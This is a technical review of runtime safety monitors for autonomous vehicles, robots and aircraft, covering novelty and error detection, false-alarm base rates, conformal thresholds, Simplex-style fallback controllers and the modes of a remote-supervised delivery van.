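The guarantee covers only false alarms. If the score is useless, an α of 5% still limits false alarms to 5%, but the monitor may miss almost every failure. The guarantee also holds only if the new run comes from the same conditions as the calibration runs, so calibrating on dry summer days does not guarantee a limit on false alarms in November rain. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) limits its guarantee to cases with no shift in the data.

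### Results from 2025 and 2026

Many recent detectors use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. These models have learned from very large collections of images and captions, so they can often recognise that traffic lights on the back of a truck are cargo.

In *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?*, Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues (2025) used a large commercial model to describe the street, infrastructure, moving objects and weather in each picture, then classify the scene as normal or anomalous. People checked and corrected about 5,000 of these classifications. The researchers used most of them to train a small open model that classifies a picture in one step, and kept 1,020 for testing. Training reduced the share of anomalies the small model missed from about half to 9%, and the trained model classified a larger share of pictures correctly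 than any of the larger models tested. However, the training and test labels came from the same process, so the score may partly measure how well the model learned to reproduce that process's labels.

Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, ran a model without special training on video clips from practice material for the British driving theory test. A compressed version of the model, which had done comparatively well on still pictures, missed 59 of the 66 hazards. The uncompressed version missed 15, but only 38% of its alarms were correct. The paper says the system meets its target of at least 80% correct alarms, but that result comes from the compressed version on still pictures. The researchers say the system must not be the only safety layer.

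*Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that judges the car's response together with the scene. A model predicts from the start of a video clip what a good driver would do, such as keep going past a stop sign printed on a billboard. The monitor then compares this prediction with the car's actual movement. A closely related version caught 65 of 70 needless reactions to harmless things, but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard, which are usually more dangerous. The clips were produced by a video generator.

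For surgical robots, Huang and colleagues trained a model on successful operations to predict how the camera's view should change after a given movement. The model transforms random noise into the expected image features, and the monitor runs this transformation backwards on the features that actually appear. If the movement was normal, the result resembles typical noise. The monitor uses the result's distance from the centre of the noise distribution as its score. They tested the monitor on four tasks and 20 types of failure.

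| Detector | Test data | Missed | False alarms | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brusnicki and colleagues | 1,020 real driving images | 9% | about 3% | 0.08 s per image |
| Runwal and colleagues | hazard-test videos | 23% (15 of 66) | 47% (84 of 180) | 0.49 s per five-second window |
| Adejumo and colleagues | 235 generated clips | 23% (25 of 110) | 12% (15 of 125) | about 47 s per clip (median, related version) |
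| Huang and colleagues | surgical robot tasks, wrist camera | 4.4% | 2.5% | 0.98 s after the failure began (mean) |

The false-alarm rate for Brusnicki and colleagues follows from their 93.8% accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of normal and anomalous images. Huang and colleagues report less favourable averages across four separately trained versions of their model, with a miss rate of 6.6% and a false-alarm rate of 4.7%.

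The first three times cover only computation, so a monitor that uses video must also wait for the frames to arrive. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 1 metre in 0.08 seconds, 7 metres in 0.49 seconds and 650 metres in 47 seconds. The figure for surgical robots is instead the delay from the start of a failure to the alarm, and it excludes failures that the monitor never detected. A short delay can also be misleading. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) points out that a detector that flags every run immediately would have the shortest delay.

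### What kind of unfamiliarity?

An unknown object, such as a deer in front of a car trained only on city streets, usually fills a small part of the image, so a score averaged over the whole image can easily miss it. Feature distance is probably a better choice if the monitor calculates it separately for each region of the image, and an ensemble can help if its networks label the object differently. A vision-language model may be able to name the deer, which would help the car choose a response.

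A known object may look familiar even when it behaves oddly. A single image can show the unusual posture of a person lying in the road, but a car rolling slowly backwards at a junction looks normal in every frame. To detect that, a monitor has to track objects over time, as Rolland and colleagues do, or predict the next moment and compare the prediction with what happens. If the context is odd, as with the stop sign on the billboard, the monitor needs general knowledge about the world. Vision-language models are the best candidates for this, although their speed and miss rates on video are still a problem.

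Simpler checks are better for detecting a degraded sensor. Reconstruction error can be misleading because a blurred image has little fine detail and may be easier to rebuild than a sharp one. A sharpness check like the one in VanAssist needs less computation and is easier to interpret. It cannot detect a frozen camera, but a monitor that uses the commanded movement can, because the image does not change as expected. Huang and colleagues included frozen cameras and simulated blood on the lens among their failure cases.

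When the whole scene shifts, for example from day to night or from one country to another, almost every pixel changes. Whole-image reconstruction error and feature distance detect such shifts well, but this sensitivity can make test results misleading. Runwal and colleagues trained a conventional image detector to separate clean roads from damaged ones, and its AUROC was nearly 1. However, the two sets of images came from different collections, taken with different cameras in different places. The researchers conclude that the detector had mostly learned to recognise the collection rather than the damage.

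Conformal *p*-values can help distinguish such a shift from a single strange object. In familiar conditions, about 5% of images have a *p*-value of 0.05 or less. If that share rises to 40% and stays there for several minutes, the surroundings as a whole have probably changed. However, one deer standing in view can also produce a long series of low values, because successive frames are nearly identical. The monitor should therefore compare images taken some distance apart.

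## How far can an alarm, or its absence, be trusted?

A detector with a low false-alarm rate can still raise many false alarms. A camera that delivers ten frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour, so a detector that flags 1% of normal frames would raise 360 false alarms an hour in a car that meets nothing unusual. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* describes a simulation, run at ten steps a second, in which the monitor raised false alarms in 0.4% to 1% of safe steps, or 144 to 360 per hour of safe operation.

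The usual remedy is to wait for several flagged frames in a row before raising an alarm. If frames were independent, three normal frames in a row would all be flagged with a probability of 0.01³, or one in a million, and a false alarm would occur about once in 28 hours. The third frame arrives 0.2 seconds after the first, and a vehicle at 50 km/h travels about 3 metres in that time. The rule also makes detection less certain, because a detector that flags 80% of the frames showing a real danger would, again assuming independence, flag all of any given three in a row only 51% of the time.

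Successive frames are not independent, however, because a shadow that confuses the detector is usually still there a tenth of a second later. Suppose that after one false flag, the next frame has a 90% chance of being flagged too. The 360 flagged frames then come in about 36 runs averaging ten frames each, and 81% of these runs last at least three frames. The three-frame rule therefore leaves about 29 false alarms an hour. To get down to one an hour, the monitor would have to wait for about 35 consecutive flagged frames, while the car travelled nearly 50 metres.

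### Why most alarms are false

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms if danger is rare. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alarm is true:

P(danger | alarm) = P(alarm | danger) × P(danger) / P(alarm).

Suppose one moment in 10,000 is dangerous, and a monitor flags 95% of dangerous moments and 1% of safe ones. In a million moments, it would flag 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 safe ones. Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms, or 0.9%, would be true. For half the alarms to be true, the monitor could flag only about one safe moment in 10,500.

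Silence is more reliable than an alarm in this example. The monitor gives no alarm in about 990,000 moments, and five of them are dangerous, so the probability of danger during silence is about 1 in 198,000, compared with 1 in 10,000 overall. This result depends on the 95% detection rate, the figure engineers find hardest to measure for unforeseen situations.

Alarms often look more reliable in tests than they would be on a road, because test sets contain far more anomalies. The small vision-language model trained by Brusnicki and colleagues missed 9% of anomalies and flagged about 3% of normal images. Half of the test images were anomalous, so about 97% of its alarms were correct. If one image in 1,000 were anomalous, only about 3% of its alarms would be correct at the same error rates.

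Overall accuracy is a poor guide for the same reason. If 10% of samples were failures, a monitor that never raised an alarm would be 90% accurate. *Centaur* (2025), a paper on driving software that adapts as it drives, tests how well a planner's uncertainty identifies its failures. Raising the alarm threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased accuracy from 35% to 71% but reduced the share of failures caught from 47% to 7%.

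### What a clean test proves

Rausch and colleagues' best digit detector missed none of 100 unknown digits, which puts its miss rate below about 3% at 95% confidence. This limit comes from the formula that Kalra and Paddock used for miles driven without a death. A detector with a miss rate of *p* would pass such a test with probability (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰, which equals 5% when *p* is 2.95%. In general, *n* trials without a miss support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the miss rate is at most about 3/*n*. Engineers therefore need about 300 trials without a miss to claim a rate of at most 1%, and about 3,000 to claim 0.1%.

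Even the 3% assumes that the 100 trials were independent samples of what the detector will meet later. Rausch and colleagues drew all the unknown digits from three classes, so the test supports a claim about new images of those three digits. It includes only three trials of new *kinds* of digit, and success in all three is compatible with a miss rate of 63%. Road tests have the same weakness if they include thousands of frames but only a few strange objects.

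Small samples also limit how engineers can set an alarm threshold. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) tested failure monitors on recordings of real robot arms, with only five runs to calibrate each alarm. With five runs, conformal prediction cannot guarantee a false-alarm rate below about 17%. The researchers set the alarm for a rate of 50% and reported no false-alarm rate for the real robots.

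### Harmless novelty and familiar failure

A monitor for unfamiliar situations detects novelty, although the calculations so far have assumed that it detects danger. A situation can be new but safe, or familiar but dangerous.

In the runway experiment in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, novelty was mostly harmless. Adding medium-strength artificial fog to the test images raised the runway detector's error rate only from 20% to 26%. (A detection counted as an error unless it closely overlapped the true runway.) A novelty monitor that compared simple image properties, such as brightness and the number of edges, with the training data rejected 79% of the foggy images. The detector had handled three quarters of the rejected images correctly.

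A novelty monitor can also miss a dangerous failure in familiar conditions. Waymo cars have driven past stopped school buses, but school buses stop on American streets every school day, so a novelty monitor would probably not have raised an alarm. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) rightly describes the possible consequences as severe, but it also calls the scenario rare.

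### Should a monitor detect novelty or predict errors?

Some researchers, including Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, conclude that monitors should look for the system's errors directly. They point out that there is no clear boundary at which data becomes "out-of-distribution", or unlike the training data. When they brightened an image classifier's test photographs in steps, its accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%, but nothing marks the step at which the photographs became out-of-distribution. Errors, by contrast, are easy to define and to count on labelled data.

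They then tested how much a perfect novelty detector would help. They could simulate one because they knew which test images were familiar. They combined it with two networks on 27 sets of unfamiliar images, which contained unknown classes, distorted pictures, or pictures altered to deceive the network. With unknown classes, where novelty and error coincide most closely, the perfect detector still missed more than 7% of the network's errors in at least half of the experiments, because the network also made errors on familiar images. With distorted and altered pictures, it missed more errors and also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly. The ranking of real monitors also depended on whether the researchers scored them on detecting novelty or on detecting errors.

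The runway experiment provides evidence for both sides. Its error monitor learns the range of internal values that the runway detector produces when it is correct, and rejects images that produce values outside that range. The figures below are shares of all images.

| Test images | Runway detector wrong | Novelty monitor: errors caught | Novelty monitor: correct results rejected | Error monitor: errors caught | Error monitor: correct results rejected |
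|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.2% | 4.1% | 15.0% | 4.0% | 6.6% |
| Medium fog | 26.1% | 19.9% | 58.7% | 5.7% | 8.6% |
| Strong noise | 81.6% | 81.6% | 18.4% | 4.7% | 8.5% |

On ordinary images, the error monitor caught as many errors as the novelty monitor while rejecting less than half as many results. In strong noise, the error monitor was nearly useless, probably because the noise also disturbed the internal values it depends on. The novelty monitor caught every error in strong noise by rejecting every image, which is reasonable when four results in five are wrong. Together, the two monitors and a check of the operational design domain caught about half of the errors on ordinary images, but they also rejected 31% of all images although the detector had handled those images correctly. About three quarters of the alarms were therefore false, even though errors were common.

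An error monitor also learns from past errors, which may not resemble those in new conditions. Jadhav and colleagues trained one on robot runs of one task, then changed both the task and the version of the robot's control model. The monitor's AUROC fell from an already poor 0.62 to 0.54, close to guessing. When the monitor's last layer was instead updated after every run, based on whether the run had succeeded, its AUROC after the change was 0.66. These updates need real failures to learn from, so the method suits a robot that may drop a cup but not a car that may crash. In the same researchers' simulations, a novelty score that used no examples of failure beat the fixed error monitor on three of five sets of tests and did worse on the other two.

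Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) also object, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, that many supposed novelty detectors rely on a classifier's features or its uncertainty, which do not measure novelty. They trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance between the dogs' features and the training features gave an AUROC of only 0.537, because the network had never needed to learn how dogs differ from cats. Relying on a classifier's uncertainty can also cause false alarms, since a familiar image may be ambiguous. These detectors can miss both a new object and the error it causes the classifier to make.

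*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes checking whether the model's internal values contain the features its answer is supposed to rely on, because an image can look valid and produce a confident answer even when those features are missing from the internal values. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats the link between novelty and error as something to test for each driving model, and stresses that its novelty score is "not a failure probability".

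Guérin and colleagues seem right that researchers should judge every monitor by the errors it catches, since errors cause harm. But engineers would still want a novelty monitor, as well as error predictors, for cases like the strong noise in the runway experiment. A test set without such cases would have made the novelty monitor appear to discard good images for no benefit. Guérin and colleagues themselves recommend including unfamiliar data when testing for errors.

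### What a false alarm costs

Rausch and colleagues accept a false-alarm rate of 20% because they consider misses worse. That is plausible for a single image, because mistaking a shadow for a child in the road is better than missing a real child.

But false alarms are far more frequent, with about 105 for every true one in the Bayes example. Suppose the monitor responds to every alarm with an emergency stop, and each true alarm prevents one accident. If more than one needless stop in 105 causes an equally serious accident, the car would be safer without the monitor. The risk from a needless stop is surely much lower than that on an empty street, but it may not be on a busy motorway. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* notes that rear-end collisions after hard braking were frequent in some road tests of autonomous vehicles.

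Robots can have a similar problem at low speed. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, points out that an immediate stop can be hazardous while a robot is balancing, carrying a load or in contact with something. If the alarm goes to a person instead, that person learns to ignore it when false alarms are frequent, and may then not respond to a true one.

How often a monitor can acceptably be wrong depends on what the system does in response to an alarm. An error rate of 20% is acceptable if the monitor only records unfamiliar scenes for the developers, since mistakes waste only some storage and an engineer's time, but the same rate would be intolerable if the monitor controls the brakes.

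### What a conformal guarantee promises

As *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) states, a conformal threshold limits false alarms in new successful runs to a chosen rate only if the data are exchangeable.

Data are exchangeable if every ordering of them is equally probable. If engineers calibrate a threshold on 99 successful runs and the next run is exchangeable with them, its highest score is equally likely to have any rank from first to hundredth, so that score has a 5% chance of being among the top five.

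The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 99 runs that the engineers might have collected. Each set gives one threshold, and the true false-alarm rate for that threshold is usually between 2% and 10%. More calibration runs narrow this range.

Dependence over time is one way exchangeability fails in practice. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) uses a conformal threshold for a two-armed robot, but warns that successive measurements from a robot are correlated and so not exchangeable. Taking one score per run helps if the runs are independent. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) examines a harder case, in which a monitor shares its scores with a model that is still learning. Overlapping observations make the scores dependent, and the learning can amplify that dependence.

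The other is a change in conditions, which many monitors are supposed to detect. Suppose that normal scores follow a bell curve on dry days, and engineers set the threshold for 5% false alarms. If rain raises every score by one standard deviation without making the system any less safe, the false-alarm rate rises to 26%. If a slightly blurred lens lowers every score by the same amount, the rate falls to 0.4%, but the blur probably lowers the scores of dangerous scenes too, so the monitor misses more of them.

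How much this matters depends on what counts as a false alarm. For a novelty monitor, a false alarm is one raised in familiar conditions, where exchangeability is at least plausible, and an alarm in the rain is arguably correct. For an error monitor, a false alarm is one raised while the system is working properly. This can also happen in the rain, and the guarantee does not cover those false alarms.

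Jadhav and colleagues measured the effect in simulated robot tasks with changes in lighting, objects and camera position. A published detector with a fixed conformal threshold and a target false-alarm rate of 10% had actual rates between 8% and 23%. Their monitor adjusts its threshold after each successful run, raising it by 0.045 after a false alarm and lowering it by 0.005 otherwise. These adjustments balance when one successful run in ten has a false alarm. Its false-alarm rate was between 8% and 9% overall, but between 19% and 37% when lighting and objects changed together. The guarantee covers only the average over all successful runs so far, so a long quiet period can offset a burst of false alarms.

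In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) instead try to prepare for the change by adding altered runs to the training and calibration data, for example runs with extra objects on the table or a reworded instruction. This improved detection in all four of their robot tests, two simulated and two real. In one of the real tests, the average F1 score rose from 0.41 to 0.54, but always predicting failure would have scored 0.73 because most runs failed. The method also relies on engineers to guess which changes will occur.

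An alarm can correctly indicate that conditions have changed without measuring how badly a guarantee has failed. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) studied conformal predictions during the COVID-19 pandemic. Standard tests detected a shift in all eight tasks, but their results barely correlated (0.19 at most) with the loss of reliability.

### A safer driver with a less useful monitor

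A separate monitor appears to avoid the need for the enormous test mileage that Kalra and Paddock calculated. If the driving software caused a hazard once in 10,000 kilometres and the monitor failed to deal with one hazard in 1,000, there would be one accident in 10 million kilometres. Engineers could check the first two figures separately with far less testing than the third would need. It seems they could also keep updating the driving software without retesting the monitor.

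In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli call this solution "illusory". They trained a neural network to drive in the CARLA simulator and saved five versions, C1 to C5, at successive stages of training. They used the same monitor with every version: conventional software that tracked obstacles with LiDAR and braked when one came too close for the car's speed.

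The researchers combined 150 routes, four levels of traffic and four random variations into 2,400 scenarios. Each version first drove every scenario without the monitor until it crashed or reached its destination. The researchers then replayed the same drives with the monitor, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before a crash, because an earlier false alarm could have slowed the car so that it never met the hazard. The monitor's coverage is the share of crashes that it prevented.

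In normal traffic, training reduced the crash rate without the monitor from 0.95 per kilometre for C1 to 0.29 for C5, but coverage also fell, from 76% to 57%. C2 and C5 were the two safest versions without the monitor.

| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor, C2 → C5 | Coverage, C2 → C5 | Crashes per km with monitor, C2 → C5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
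| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

C5 drove better than C2 at every level of traffic, but with the monitor added, the car crashed more often under C5 than under C2. A larger share of C5's remaining errors was too difficult for the monitor to detect. An engineer who measured coverage with C2 and assumed it applied to C5 would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre, when the actual average was 0.174.

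These cars crashed every few kilometres, so the numbers are a poor guide to how a commercial vehicle would perform. The experiment used only one sequence of training, and the difference in normal traffic is small enough to be chance. The monitor also could not cause accidents by braking needlessly, which makes it look better than it is. The researchers present the result as proof that the effect can occur, and say they don't know how common it is. But that proof is enough to undermine a safety argument that assumes the effect doesn't occur. The researchers recommend testing the driving software and the monitor together after every update, which brings back much of the work that the monitor seemed to avoid.

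### Why failure probabilities do not simply multiply

The probability of an accident is the probability that the driving software fails, multiplied by the probability that the monitor fails *when the driving software has failed*. Coverage measures this second probability correctly, but only for the version tested. Using the monitor's average miss rate over all situations instead adds a further error, because situations that are difficult for one component are often difficult for the other.

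Suppose that 90% of situations are clear and 10% are foggy, and that within each kind the two components fail independently.

| | Clear (90%) | Foggy (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving software fails | 0.1% | 5% | 0.59% |
| Monitor would miss it | 2% | 40% | 5.8% |
| Both fail | 0.002% | 2% | 0.20% |

Both components fail together in 0.20% of situations, about six times the 0.034% obtained by multiplying their average failure probabilities. The probability that both fail is the product of the averages plus the covariance of the two failure probabilities across situations. The covariance is zero if difficulty for one component is unrelated to difficulty for the other. It can be negative if the monitor is strongest where the driving software is weakest, which designers hope to achieve by giving the monitor a different sensor.

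Using a different sensor does not remove every shared cause of failure. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists software, communication, calibration and power supply as things that redundant components may share. Ruchkin and colleagues note that a single blurry sonar image can cause several errors at once.

The average miss rate is also a poor guide to what to improve. In the example, halving the monitor's misses in clear conditions would reduce its average miss rate from 5.8% to 4.9%, but would prevent fewer than 1% of the joint failures. Halving its misses in fog would prevent almost half of them.

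## What should the system do when a monitor raises an alarm?

The system can switch to a simpler controller. The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha introduced, has two controllers that can each operate the machine: a high-performance controller that is too complex to verify fully, and a high-assurance controller that does less but can be checked thoroughly. A decision module uses the high-performance controller while that is safe and otherwise switches to the high-assurance one.

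Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a program that sorts a list. A fast sorting program may contain errors, but a checker needs only one pass through the result to confirm that it is in order. A protective layer lets the fast program rearrange items but not add, change or delete them. If the result is wrong or late, a slow, verified program sorts the list instead, so the combination always sorts correctly, however bad the fast program is.

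Commands to a vehicle are harder to check, because often nobody can say whether a steering command is correct. Sha's decision module therefore checks the state it would lead to. The module rejects any command that might take the system outside the states that the simple controller can stabilise, and accepts all others. The Boeing 777 uses this principle. Its normal flight controller is new and complex, while its secondary controller is based on the control laws of the older 747. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range that the secondary one can handle.

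### Switching before the last moment

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies all safety constraints and operational limits. The recoverable region is a smaller set of states. From any state in it, the simple controller can keep the system inside the region from then on. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash.

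Suppose a car is driving at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, and its simple controller can only brake. With the braking delay and deceleration assumed earlier for the delivery van, the car needs 15 metres to stop, so any gap of at least 15 metres is recoverable.

The decision module checks the gap ten times a second. At one check the gap is 15.4 metres and the car can still stop in time, so a module that used only the present state would leave the complex controller in charge. By the next check the gap is 14.4 metres, and if the car brakes then, it hits the obstacle at about 9 km/h. The complex controller might also accelerate between the two checks. At 3 metres per second squared, the car would cover about 1 metre, reach 10.3 metres per second and then need almost 15.8 metres to stop. The module therefore has to switch away from the complex controller when the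 gap falls below about 16.8 metres.

According to the 2020 paper, designers often set this margin by shrinking the recoverable region by an amount based on the state's maximum rate of change and the length of a time step. A larger margin is safer, but the system then takes control away from the better controller more often.

Designers also need a rule for switching back. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) returns control to the high-performance controller once the system is safe and stable, and uses a dwell time for the high-assurance controller. Without a delay, the two controllers could alternate rapidly, as one brakes the car just inside the boundary and the other immediately drives it back to the boundary.

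Abate, Feron and Coogan (2019) point out in *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* that a monitor that only detects violations may recognise an impending one when the system can no longer avoid it. They instead require the complex controller to supply a plan of its next few commands. At every step, the assurance mechanism simulates these commands and checks that they lead back to a region where the backup controller can guarantee safety. If they do, the system carries out the first command and stores the others. If the next plan fails the check, the system follows the stored commands back to that region, and the backup controller takes over.

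This lets a system leave the backup controller's region for a while. A car overtaking a lorry on a country road, for example, can't safely stop in the oncoming lane, but it may have a plan for pulling in ahead of the lorry. The method depends on the accuracy of the simulation, which here would have to predict the oncoming traffic. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) similarly uses run-time checks so that engineers don't have to prove the backup controller safe in advance.

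All these designs depend on knowing which states are recoverable, a limitation that *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) still identifies in recent work. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha note that physical failures can change how a system moves, so that the original Simplex design no longer works. Similarly, if ice halves the deceleration in the example, the car needs 25 metres to stop, and a switch at 16.8 metres leads to a collision at about 23 km/h. The decision module and the simple controller must also run in every control cycle. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) gives the example of an operating-system fault that crashes one of them and removes the protection.

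### Run-time assurance in aviation

Aerospace engineers use the term "run-time assurance" for mechanisms that check a controller's commands during operation and replace or modify unsafe ones. The controller may be a person. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up. According to Hobbs and colleagues, it completed the recovery less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

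The industry standard ASTM F3269-21 describes a general version of this arrangement for aircraft. *A Hierarchy of Monitoring Properties for Autonomous Systems*, by Schirmer, Torens and colleagues, summarises it as a safety monitor that switches from a complex function to an "assured" recovery function. A function is assured if there is sufficient evidence that its developers worked with acceptable rigour. Another consideration in the standard is whether the monitor and the recovery functions together cover all the critical tasks.

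A switch replaces the whole command, which can be more than the situation requires. Hobbs and colleagues also describe filters that choose the safe command closest to the one requested. If gentle braking is enough, a filter can apply it where a switch would start an emergency stop.

They argue that engineers don't have to repeat the verification when they change the main controller, because an assured mechanism keeps the system safe whatever that controller does. Such a mechanism can correct any unsafe command, provided that it has an accurate model and accurate information about the system's state. Avoiding the ground comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, since terrain doesn't move and maps of it exist, but city traffic is much further from meeting them. The argument doesn't cover the monitor simulated in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, which had blind spots. Further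 training of the driving software made that monitor less effective, because the software determined how often the car encountered those blind spots.

### Making the controller supply evidence

If a car's perception software misses an obstacle, a Simplex decision module that relies on the same software will calculate that the car is safe. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) considers giving the monitor its own simplified perception and concludes that this doesn't work. It argues that a monitor should be simple enough to verify, should intervene only when necessary, and should prevent accidents in a wide range of ordinary conditions. These aims conflict in snow, for example, because a laser scanner receives reflections from snowflakes close to the car. A monitor that intervenes when 10% of the scanner's points are close could miss a motorcycle that accounts for fewer,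 while one with a much lower threshold would brake for the snow. Software that can tell snow from obstacles would solve this, but it may be too complex to verify.

In Certified Control, the main controller does the difficult work and submits a certificate with each proposed action. The certificate contains sensor readings that support the action, and the sensor signs them electronically so that the controller can select readings but can't invent them. To drive on through snow, the controller removes the points it attributes to snowflakes and submits the rest. The monitor then makes three checks:

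- Distance: no point is closer than the car's stopping distance.
- Spread: the points extend across the whole width and height of the lane ahead.
- Density: the gaps between neighbouring points stay below set limits.

Each reflection is evidence that the line from the scanner to that point is clear. If the points are dense enough, no obstacle that is both wider and taller than the permitted gaps can be within the stopping distance. If the controller mistakes a branch for snow and removes its points, the remaining points leave too large a gap, and the monitor rejects the certificate.

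Jackson and colleagues tested this on a one-tenth-scale car, using scraps of paper as snow and plastic cables as branches. The monitor accepted a certificate when there was enough space behind the paper and rejected one when the controller had wrongly filtered out the cables. The researchers proved by hand that the monitor's code meets its specification, and used an automatic solver to check, for rows of up to 100 points, that the specification rules out obstacles of the stated size.

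The monitor has 32 lines of code, and the controller functions that produce the certificate have 2,162. Of those 2,162 lines, 2,064 belong to two existing software libraries and 98 are new certificate code. The comparison fairly measures how much code engineers would otherwise have to verify, but it overstates the difference in complexity.

The certificate describes only size and shape, so the monitor can't distinguish a paper bag from a falling rock. A tall, thin pole could also fit between the points. The car may stop on a clear road because a bug prevented the controller from producing a good certificate. Jackson and colleagues consider such a stop reasonable in general, but admit that it becomes a problem when the intervention is risky. Their design still needs a safe action to take after the monitor rejects a certificate.

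A monitor that checks the controller's certificates works somewhat like a monitor for unfamiliar situations. In conditions the designers didn't consider, the controller will probably fail to produce a valid certificate, so the monitor will intervene without using any record of tests.

### The cage's five driving modes

The VanAssist project's version of the connected dependability cage stops the vehicle after an alarm, and a person then decides how much autonomy to restore to the automated driving system. This version has no second controller. Aniculaesei and colleagues defined five driving modes in 2023.

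| Mode | What happens | Who is responsible for the driving |
|---|---|---|
| Fully autonomous | The system drives without restrictions and needs a larger free safe zone | The system |
| Limited autonomous | The system drives with restrictions, such as a lower speed, and needs a smaller free safe zone | The system and the remote operator together |
| Remote manual | A person drives over the data link | The remote operator |
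| In-place manual | A person drives from inside the vehicle | That driver |
| Emergency stop | The vehicle brakes | The safety driver, usually the remote operator |

The mode-control component changes the mode in response to the monitor's results and to requests from the control centre.

| Change | Who or what can start it |
|---|---|
| Into emergency stop | The cage, if it is switched on and either requirement fails; or the remote operator |
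| From emergency stop to any other mode | The safety driver only |
| From full to limited autonomy | The remote operator |
| From limited to full autonomy | The remote operator; the vehicle can ask, but the operator must confirm that the path is clear |
| Into either manual mode | The remote operator |

The machine can therefore stop itself, but only a person can release it. A Simplex system usually returns control automatically because its designers trust the test for a safe state. The delivery van's test is weaker because the safe zone can be free while a child standing beside it is about to run after a ball, so it makes sense to have a person look first. The drawback is that every false alarm also requires a person.

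Limited autonomy relaxes the rule that triggered the alarm. Suppose a dustbin stands close to the van's path on a narrow street. It lies inside the safe zone for normal driving, so the van stops, and it would stop again if it resumed in the same mode. At a lower speed the van needs less room to stop, so it can pass the bin with a smaller safe zone. Because this removes part of the safety margin, the remote operator has to supervise and shares responsibility.

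The degradation is also less gradual than you would expect from the list of modes. Aniculaesei and colleagues explained in 2025 that an obstacle in the zone and an unusable camera image both count as critical failures and lead directly to an emergency stop. They left two improvements to future work: distinguishing less serious failures, and letting the vehicle go from full to limited autonomy without stopping, for instance to steer gently around an obstacle.

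A remote operator can also become responsible for the vehicle before having looked at the screen. The safety driver is responsible during an emergency stop, and the cage can start one on its own.

### What a proof about the modes establishes

The Clausthal group built mode control as a finite state machine, a model with a fixed set of modes and rules for moving between them. They used SCADE, a commercial tool for safety-critical software that can generate code corresponding exactly to the model. SCADE also includes a model checker, which checks every reachable state of the model against a given rule. If a state breaks the rule, the checker returns the sequence of steps that led there.

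This is practical because the model is small. There are five driving modes, the cage is on or off, the safe zone has three possible conditions, the camera image is valid or invalid, and the operator requests one of five modes or none. That makes 360 combinations, leaving out speed and steering angle. Two useful rules for such a model are

G ( *K* ∧ *V* → X *E* ) and G ( *E* ∧ ¬*R* → X *E* ),

where *K* means that the cage is on, *V* that a requirement fails, *E* that the vehicle is in emergency stop, *R* that the operator has requested another mode, and X "at the next moment". The first rule requires a stop after every violation, and the second forbids the vehicle to release itself.

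If the operator requests full autonomy just as an obstacle enters the safe zone, and the software processes requests before alarms, the vehicle will drive off. Testers might easily miss this coincidence, but a model checker would find it. In the parcel vehicle that Aslam and colleagues showed in Hamburg, mode control took the monitor's current results into account when carrying out an operator's request.

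In a modest result reported in 2025, Aniculaesei and colleagues verified that the system is always in one of its defined modes: full autonomy, limited autonomy, remote manual driving or emergency stop. They add that the vehicle remains in a safe state throughout a transfer of responsibility if delays in the sensors and the data link are negligible.

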